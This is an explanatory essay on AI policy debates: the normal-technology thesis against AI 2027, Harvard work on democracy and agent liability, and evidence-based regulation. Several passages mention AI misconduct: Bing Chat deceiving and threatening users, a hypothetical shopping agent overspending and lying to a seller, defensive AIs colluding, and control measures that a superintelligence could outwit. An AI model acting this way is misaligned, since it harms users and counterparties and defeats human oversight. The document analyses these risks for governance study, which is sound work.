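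Their best-known opponents are the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The group challenged the essay claim by claim in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

### From the laboratory to the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing a method, building a product and getting people to use it happen at different speeds. Benefits and harms come mostly from use, so faster invention doesn't necessarily bring equally fast change. In a World Bank presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan split adoption into two stages, each with its own measure.

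| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps people | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning takes time; safety worries |
| Wider adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

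A model that passes the bar exam has done well on a benchmark, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

Some of the evidence comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are harder to test for safety. One sepsis tool seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

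The AI Futures Project thinks these examples describe the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital holds long meetings before it buys a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from using it for something important. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

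This answer is reasonable for medicine but less so for AI companies, which face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as they have built it. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on those companies, along with governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think it matters more than intelligence. In their view, people owe their power more to tools than to biology, and AI is another tool. Computers beat people at chess because chess depends heavily on calculation, but few real-world tasks do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

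The AI Futures Project sees no reason to assume that forecasting accuracy is limited to today's human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, first when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified unusually accurate forecasters and later through better ways of combining many people's estimates. Someone writing in 1980 might have assumed that forecasts could never be more accurate than those of professional pundits.

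Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability isn't fixed either, and that new tools, including AI, will help human forecasters. This makes their prediction harder to test, because if a human team won with help from a powerful model, both sides could cite the result as support. A fair contest would have to limit the team to the "simple automated tools" that the prediction mentions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, would lead to superintelligence, because drug trials and economic experiments take time however good the researcher is. The AI Futures Project replies that future systems may need far less data, noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars took two decades to develop.

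### Safety outside the model

A chatbot asked for a persuasive email may be unable to distinguish a salesperson's request from that of a fraudster seeking passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where the email arrives, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. Companies can also monitor AI systems and let them make important decisions only after they have proved reliable in minor ones. The two call this control, as opposed to alignment, or training a model to act on people's values. They wrote in the guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

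The AI Futures Project agrees that control can work while AI is no more capable than people. The group compares using it against a superintelligence to relying on a secure website to keep out Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Defensive AI systems might also be misaligned and collude with the systems they were meant to stop. Companies also skip precautions. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the group describes as untested, and millions of people kept using it.

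Narayanan and Kapoor present their economic and safety arguments as largely separate, so that a reader can accept one without the other. But both arguments depend on the assumption that superintelligence is either impossible or a confused idea. If that assumption is wrong, the safety argument is weakened more, because defences such as spam filters would not work against a system that can outwit the people who run them.

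### Risks without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor say published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They say nobody can estimate the chance from past cases, as an insurer does for car crashes, or work it out as a poker player does from the cards. That criticism would also apply to the percentages from MIT's 272 experts. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when further research might show that it is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question.

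Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a different sort of risk, but the AI Futures Project points out that skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the danger that AI might erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of how that would happen. The AI Futures Project also recalls early March 2020, when some people thought a coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to worry about.

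Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, because they thought the two sides were talking past each other. They favour policies that don't depend on an estimate of how likely a disaster is. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, is worth having whether the chance of an AI-assisted attack is 0.1% or 10%. For costly measures, though, a government has to judge at least roughly how likely the disaster is.

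### Resilience before restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but not the one about danger. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treated AI as abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). They wrote that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. The risk of misuse depends, in their view, on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

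They want governments to give stronger justification for measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden toolmakers for what criminals do, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. That includes testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying outsiders who report software flaws, and tracking who can get dangerous biological materials.

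"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restricting access to AI would gain a few months at most. Open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones, and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues thought chips came close to being one, but they too wanted to use any delay to build defences, so the two proposals could work together.

Resilience requires laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at all this. They see this weakness as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking. However, if hospitals still have poor defences when attackers are due to get better tools, delaying those tools by even a few months could prevent a lot of harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run.

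### Eleven points of agreement

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

Much of it concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology before that point. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrives and people put it to use within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

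They think AI might match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Since nobody has solved alignment, they want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling nuclear weapons and other critical systems. They also support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They all think it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid AI progress in secret.

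The two sides still disagree about what will happen once AI can do AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically, and its authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data to slow progress.

### The speed premise in 2026

Both sides underestimated AI in at least one respect, because they expected that in early 2029 it would still be unable to discover new science independently. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong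 writer djbinder also counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

These proofs belong to the first stage in Narayanan's table, so they don't refute the claim about speed. A proof needs no customers or clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that a sudden breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. Their position is consistent, but it means that very little that happens in a laboratory could count against it.

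AI research is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the companies that invent the tools also use them. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by 24 experts on eight research tasks. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's base models had improved at predicting unseen code about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. Neither finding proves that AI caused the acceleration, but together they fit the AI Futures Project's expectations better than those of Narayanan and Kapoor, who in 2025 thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement.

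Narayanan has since put more emphasis on this exception. In 2025 the two said their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and admitted only in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement broke with the past. Narayanan still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but expected jobs to change radically.

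So far, employment mostly fits the thesis. Thompson's evidence, as Kapoor and Narayanan summarise it, was average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. However, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. It attributed the shortfall to employers not hiring and named AI as a possible cause. But the report dates the decline from April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, so AI can hardly have started it, though it could explain some of the later losses.

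### The research it favours

If benefits and harms depend on use, researchers should study how people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want better measures of how far AI has spread, and are working out which laws and institutions delay useful applications. They also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, and planned to turn it into an early warning system for abilities that could transform real work. In February 2026 the Berkman Klein Center announced a paper they co-wrote, which proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. For example, a travel company needs to know how often an agent books the right flight and whether its mistakes are minor or send people to the wrong city.

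The view that AI is a normal technology gives researchers less reason to write scenarios for 2035, estimate the probability of extinction or work out how to align a superintelligence, but it does not justify ignoring present harms. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on problems such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI safety research focuses too heavily on harmful capabilities, and have asked for more funding for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replied that at major AI conferences, papers on concerns such as bias and fairness already outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Studies of how a hospital or a bank adopts AI belong to neither group, so the ratio can't show whether such studies need more funding.

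## Harvard: law, democracy and who decides

Narayanan, Kapoor and their critics disagree mainly about how fast AI will change society. Several people at Harvard start instead with questions of authority: who may decide to build very advanced AI, who has to pay when it causes harm, and how the public can take part. Even a reliable forecast of AI's effects wouldn't answer these questions, because it wouldn't establish who has the right to choose the technology.

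The fullest statement of this view is *AGI and Democracy*, a short essay from the Ash Center, the part of Harvard Kennedy School that studies democracy. Its authors are Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and is now executive director of the Berkman Klein Center. Lazar and Pascal (2024) ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. They define AGI as a computer system that can do any mental task at least as well as the median person.

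### The argument of "AGI and Democracy"

In a democracy, citizens govern together as equals, usually through representatives. Lazar and Pascal think AGI could change a democracy's economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. A few people at a few companies are choosing to build it. Lazar and Pascal consider this undemocratic even if the companies mean well, because a board of directors can't represent everyone whose life AGI would change. Public debate had concentrated on guardrails, or rules that make development safer. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether to build AGI, and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

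Human cloning was an easier case because few people expected it to bring military power or large profits. Companies launched the smartphone without a public vote, so the argument depends on AGI having much larger effects than other inventions.

Some AI companies already ask ordinary people how their models should behave, but the companies still choose the questions. Lazar and Pascal expect that when the public interest conflicts with profit, for instance over which data to train on, investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will prevail. They therefore want much deeper public oversight and a "public option", a well-funded developer that works purely in the public interest. The National AI Research Resource, a US government scheme, could be a start, but they thought it would need about ten times the commitment.

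Their last step assumes that researchers have made AGI safe and controllable. Such a system would probably be better than most people at governing. A city might first let it schedule building inspections, then write the building rules, and eventually decide which problems the council should address. Each handover would look sensible, but by the end citizens would no longer govern themselves, even though no AI had rebelled. An off switch would offer little protection, because decades of experience with automation show that people supervise badly when a machine does nearly all the work. Using some AGIs to control others wouldn't put people back in charge either.

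A purely technical safety programme could miss this route to disaster. But governments already delegate big decisions, for example to central banks, and legislatures can take the power back. Handing work to AGI would end democracy only if governments could not in practice take it back, perhaps because no official still knew how to do the job. Lazar and Pascal say the change might be irreversible, but don't show that it would be.

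They accepted in early 2024 that AI was far from AGI and that existing harms, such as discrimination and mass surveillance, were more pressing. They still wanted the debate to start immediately, because the leading developers expected to succeed within two to five years and even some prominent sceptics didn't rule out AGI within the decade. If the public waited for proof, the companies might make the decision first. This is a good reason to start a debate, which has few downsides, but a ban would need a stronger case because its downsides could be large. The MINT Lab, Lazar's research group, now writes that AGI already exists under some definitions. If it does, the companies built it without the public decision that the essay called for.

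### Too slow, or overtaken

One objection is that democracy is too slow, since a citizens' assembly may need months to reach a conclusion and a leading company can release several models in that time. An essay that the Ash Center recommends argues in response that societies should invest in faster democratic methods, including panels of representative citizens, AI tools that help them deliberate, and processes that work across borders. California already has a state-run deliberation programme, the first in the United States, and the Ash Center reports that a new law aims to make it last. Such panels would suit broad decisions, such as which kinds of system to allow, better than decisions about individual releases. In aviation, similarly, voters elect a legislature, which sets up a regulator to approve new aircraft.

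The other objection is harder to answer. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that superintelligence will bring a decisive military and economic advantage. If a democracy held back and an authoritarian rival did not, the democracy's citizens could end up ruled by a government they had never elected. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation.

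Some opponents reply that the race itself is the danger. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* compares it to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Pascal also co-wrote *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which the Ash Center published. A public developer could let a country compete without leaving the decisions to companies. But public ownership doesn't guarantee public control. The government owned the original Manhattan Project, and voters learned of it only after the bomb was dropped.

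An elected government may also be less cautious than a company. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous lethal attacks or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, the defence secretary then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued. Anyone who thinks elected officials should have the last word on AI has to explain whether that applies to this case.

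### From internet law to AI agents

The Berkman Klein Center's work on advanced AI grew out of its work on the internet. In the center's 2025 update, co-founder Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, recalls that anyone could build on the early internet without a government licence. He still thinks that openness was a good trade-off, but he wants firmer rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

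In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast, Zittrain uses two Amazon booksellers to illustrate the problem. One seller's software set its price 1% below the rival's, and the other's went about 30% above. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 29% a round. At that rate, a $20 book would pass $2 million in fewer than 50 rounds, and the actual book reached roughly that price. Modern agents can choose their own methods, act outside the chat window, and keep running after their owner has lost interest.

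Zittrain borrows one remedy from internet engineering. A network discards a data packet after it has passed through a limited number of machines, so lost packets don't circulate forever. An agent could similarly be made to stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarted it. Agents could also carry the equivalent of a license plate, which lets the authorities trace an owner without identifying the owner to the public. Zittrain would encourage people to use these labels by capping the liability of those who do. He compares unlabelled AI models to asbestos, a useful material that someone later has to find and remove.

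In February 2026 Zittrain, Pascal and Josh Joseph, the centre's chief AI scientist, held a closed workshop on these ideas, prompted by the attention Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was receiving. Participants discussed whether companies, regulators or a new collaboration should set standards for identifying agents, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026). A second workshop in March considered how closely to tie an agent to its owner and what to do about large teams of agents that could influence markets or democratic institutions.

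The Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026) criticizes public debate for being "still stuck talking about guardrails and the speed of development". Lazar and Pascal had also found guardrails too narrow a subject, but they wanted the public to decide whether to proceed. The workshops largely assumed that agents would spread and discussed what form this should take.

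Companies and engineers are already answering part of that question. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* describes a Google protocol that lets AI agents from different firms work together, and proposals at the internet's main standards body for proving who authorised an agent. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Allison Stanger (2026) warns that a few private firms are writing rules for public life without citizens' involvement. Stanger was formerly at the Ash Center's Allen Lab, which studies how to renew democracy.

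Berkman Klein's researchers have also proposed a technical control. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring an agent's "agency" separately from its intelligence, by how rigidly it keeps its preferences, how far it works without guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal. A language model represents information internally as long lists of numbers. Boddy and Joseph would train a simple statistical probe to find the direction *v* in which those numbers move when, say, persistence rises. Software would then change the model's internal state *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the change, and a second probe would check whether the agent had reached the chosen level.

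Regulators could then require tests before release, set lower limits for agents in sensitive industries, and forbid any agent above a fixed ceiling. Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method still needs empirical testing. A ceiling would also do little against misuse, since a model with very low agency could still explain how to make a pathogen.

### Who is liable when an agent acts for a user

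Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to buy a used espresso machine for at most $3,000. The agent agrees to pay $4,500. It also persuades the seller to hold the machine by falsely claiming that the café belongs to a national chain.

If the owner had sent a human buyer, American law would be fairly clear. The owner would have to pay the $4,500 only if the owner's own words or conduct had given the seller good reason to think the buyer was allowed to spend that much. Otherwise, the seller could usually claim compensation from the buyer. The buyer would also be personally liable for the lie, and the owner might be too.

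Nobody can sue the AI agent, because the law doesn't treat it as a person and it owns nothing. The loss has to fall on the café owner, the company that supplied the agent, or the seller. Most American states have laws under which automated systems can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. These laws help show that a contract exists, but they don't determine who should bear the extra $1,500 when a system exceeds its user's limit.

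It is harder still to hold anyone liable for the lie, because fraud normally requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The owner knew nothing about the lie, and the developer had never heard of the café. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, warn that legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. The seller could claim negligence instead, but would have to prove that the owner was careless in supervising the agent or the developer was careless in designing it.

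Either the owner or the company could reasonably be charged. The owner chose to use the agent and benefits from its work. The company is better able to test and correct the agent and to spread the cost of its mistakes across all its customers. The case for charging the company would be stronger if the agent chose that machine because the company earned a commission on it. Zittrain thinks agents should owe their users the loyalty that a financial adviser owes a client.

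AI companies might try to claim the immunity that a 1990s law gives online platforms for what their users post. Zittrain told Harvard Magazine that this would be difficult, because a model's output comes from the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the White House recommended in 2026 that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. That could protect a developer when an owner tells an agent to lie, but it is less clear that it would when the owner doesn't, as in this case.

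The law of human agents also suggests how to prevent the dispute. It sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification, and it limits when an agent may delegate a job. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, applies this law to AI. An AI agent designed along these lines would have contacted the owner before offering more than $3,000.

### Suing the developers

In the Berkman Klein Center's February 2026 talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making liability the centre of AI governance for larger harms. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. They would also have to buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous, and courts could award punitive damages to deal with risks that no insurer would cover.

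Ordinary damages would give developers too little financial reason to spend on safety. If a hypothetical model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than its own worth, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a twentieth of what the risk would justify. Courts could narrow the gap by adding punitive damages after smaller accidents that arose from the same danger. This works only if a smaller accident happens first, and an engineered pandemic might occur without one.

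Lawyers can sometimes act before an accident happens. Tyler Whitmer, who runs a non-profit that brings lawsuits over AI safety, spoke at the centre in March 2026. He had co-written letters asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), the letters helped win major concessions when the company restructured.

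Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information. In May 2025 a court refused to dismiss a case against Character.AI over the death of a boy who had become dependent on its chatbots (Center for Humane Technology, *Policy in Action*). The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Ziosi and colleagues found that outside assessors often lack this kind of access. But many cases settle before the evidence becomes public, and the evidence in a suit about one death may include nothing about other risks, such as biological weapons.

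Neither Weil nor Whitmer works at Harvard, and student groups co-sponsored both talks, so the talks are better evidence of interest than of a research programme. The centre's interests also remain wide. Topics at Harvard Law School events in autumn 2026 included the "constitutions" that companies write for their models, AI's potential to surpass humanity, and chatbots that imitate the dead.

### Security at the Belfer Center

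Harvard's more direct work on catastrophe is at the Kennedy School's Belfer Center, which has studied nuclear weapons for decades. In September 2024 the center launched a programme on emerging technology whose aims include "managing extreme risks" from AI, quantum computing and biotechnology (Belfer Center, 2024). One of the first fellows, Anatoly Levshin, led a study group on how states use AI in military bargaining and crisis diplomacy.

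Two larger projects followed in 2025. IB3 brings together officials, companies and academics to work on biosecurity and AI-enabled biotechnology. Move37 develops AI tools for negotiation and crisis management. Amadae at Cambridge worries that leaders in a nuclear crisis will rely on AI that favours escalation, so the value of Move37 will depend on whether its tools avoid that tendency.

AI was still a small part of the Belfer Center's work. The centre reported more than 60 events on nuclear security and strategic stability in 2025. But in September 2026, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards and contributes to the International AI Safety Report, joined its faculty as an assistant professor (Belfer Center, 2026). A faculty post makes the subject a more secure part of Harvard's work than a fellowship or a series of talks would.

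### Lawful decisions and safe ones

Casper, Zittrain and two other Harvard scholars co-wrote *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* with researchers from Oxford, Stanford and Princeton. The paper proposes designing AI systems to follow the law as a person would have to, whether or not the law formally applies to AI. Today a model mostly follows its developer's rules and its user's wishes. Laws in a democracy have a better claim to obedience, since citizens can find out who made them and vote those people out.

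Kolt and colleagues call following the law a "lower bound" for AI agents and expect other safety methods to remain necessary. Someone also has to choose which country's laws an agent should follow when its user, developer and servers are in three different countries. Following the law might not prevent the slow transfer of government to AGI that Lazar and Pascal fear, because every step could be legal.

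Voters could approve an AI project after a fair and well-informed debate, and the system could still escape control or help someone build a weapon. To decide well, they would need to know how likely such outcomes are and which safeguards work. Harvard's lawyers and political theorists have produced little evidence on either point, whereas the Oxford programme treats measurement as the central task. Even with good measurements, a society would still have to decide how much risk to accept and who should accept it on behalf of everyone else.

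## How much evidence should regulation wait for?

Governments have to decide how much risk to accept from AI before anyone has measured that risk well. The 2025 International AI Safety Report called this an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary. But if governments wait and AI suddenly becomes much more capable, they may have no time to prepare.

Evidence-based AI policy is the view that rules, especially costly or hard-to-reverse ones, should rest on scientific evidence of harm and of what works. Researchers at the university centres rarely reject this view in general, but they disagree about how strong the evidence has to be and what governments should do until they have it.

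### A high standard for costly rules

The dispute grew out of SB 1047, a California bill intended to prevent catastrophes from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Some members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

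That month 17 researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They didn't define "highly committal", but the term would presumably cover a ban or a licensing system and not a duty to publish test results.

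They reasoned that a major law can do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risk. American and European rules, for example, singled out models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the group saw no solid evidence for the thresholds chosen. A badly chosen threshold could burden the developers of harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

The group wanted more research on risks ranging from scams to extreme ones, and on how much AI adds to each. It also proposed that researchers and officials agree in advance on a blueprint that matches possible events to responses. Experts who disagree about whether or when AI will help novices make pathogens might still agree that if a model passed a certain test, its developer should restrict access to it.

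Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that many of the people calling for evidence were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. It suspected that they wanted governments to ignore such risks until more was known. That is a fair concern about calls for evidence in general, but it fits Bommasani and colleagues poorly, because they expected much riskier models in the near future and wanted an early warning system as soon as possible.

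In July 2025 the 17, with three additional authors, published a fuller version in the journal *Science*. They pointed out that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health officials rely on trials and observational data, while economic officials also use theory and forecasts. Most of the article is about how governments could produce evidence on AI:

- encourage developers to test models before release and let trusted outsiders test them too, with public details of who paid and how much access the testers had
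- make large AI companies disclose their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments
- track harm after release, partly through reports of incidents
- protect outside researchers from legal action when they test models in good faith

The last proposal deals with a practical obstacle. To find out how easily someone could misuse a model, researchers often have to get around its safeguards, which usually breaks the company's terms of service. They risk losing their accounts or being sued.

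The *Science* article, which came after the group had heard from its critics, also acknowledged that the tobacco industry and others had used calls for evidence to excuse inaction. It did not repeat the demand for a high standard.

### Why the existing evidence may mislead

The main reply came from two computer scientists at MIT and one at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence but argue that the evidence now available is biased, so a government that waits for it to become convincing will systematically neglect some risks.

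One bias comes from what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Regulators and other developers could have learned from one, but publishing it would have been bad publicity.

Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly check whether a model makes openly racist statements, but it takes more work to find out whether it associates certain groups with worse jobs. Models trained to avoid open bias still show this subtler kind. Standard tests can also mislead. One review that Casper and colleagues cite found that many safety tests mostly measured how capable a model was.

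The third bias is towards risks that have a precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings. A good record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Challenger is an awkward example, however, because there were warnings. The harder case for AI is a danger for which nobody has a specific warning.

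Casper and colleagues also think researchers overlook people unlike themselves. Most work on fairness reflects Western concerns such as race and gender, with less on caste or India's 22 official languages.

Nearly all of the examples Casper and colleagues give are of biases that hide harm, though some biases exaggerate it. For example, a researcher who gets a model to behave alarmingly in a contrived test has a more publishable result than one who tries and fails. They are right that regulators can't take the published evidence at face value, but this doesn't show that the true risk is higher than it looks.

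### Rules whose purpose is to find things out

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which sets requirements for how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a rule that packets must list nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see regulators' lack of knowledge as a reason to introduce process rules that require information now.

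They list 15 objectives, all meant to produce evidence whatever the risk turns out to be. Governments could:

- set up institutes to study AI and test models
- require developers to register frontier models, including those used only internally
- require risk assessments, both by the developer and by an independent party
- require reports on how people use a model after release
- require developers to document their computing power, security and shutdown procedures
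- protect whistleblowers
- require prompt reports of serious incidents

Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about recording a design flaw in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later read it to a jury. If every developer had to document its risks and courts could compare the documents, a company that had done less than its competitors would be easier to sue. Casper and colleagues expect this to push safety standards up.

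In February 2025 they checked how far seven jurisdictions had met the 15 objectives. Their entries add up as follows.

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
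| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, Britain and the United States each had only one objective in place, a government institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents as the paper proposes. The count weights every objective equally and covers national rules at the time, so it is a rough guide to how much governments could learn.

One complaint is that these measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to take some of the most demanding steps. That is less reassuring for a smaller company that has promised nothing and would have to pay for an independent assessment. Another complaint is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues respond that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

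The two kinds of rule can be hard to tell apart, though. If courts punish a developer for testing less than its competitors, the paperwork requirement has become a minimum standard for testing, and it could delay a release much as a direct limit would.

### The charge of undisclosed company ties

Casper and colleagues also criticised the 2024 statement because five of its 17 authors had company affiliations that it did not disclose. Joelle Pineau was a vice president of AI research at Meta. Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl) had co-founded companies. Future AI rules might affect all these firms. A policymaker who saw only university affiliations could have mistaken the statement for the view of disinterested academics.

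In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and that the statement reflected only their personal views. The note did not name the companies, and Casper and colleagues considered it inadequate. But the acknowledgements in the *Science* version listed company roles for eight of the 20 authors, including Li, Stoica and Liang.

The original omission was a real failing in a document meant to influence legislation, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong or that the companies shaped it. Some of what the statement recommended, such as more disclosure by developers, would cost those companies money, but the high standard of evidence it called for could save them a lot.

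### California's compromise

After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, for advice on frontier AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025, and it took a broader view of evidence than the veto had suggested. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard was a senior adviser, and Narayanan reviewed a draft.

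The working group counted simulations, theory and historical comparisons as evidence, in addition to observed harm. It noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that one would do terrible damage. It also described how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming accurately while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. Outside experts with access to that research could have warned governments earlier.

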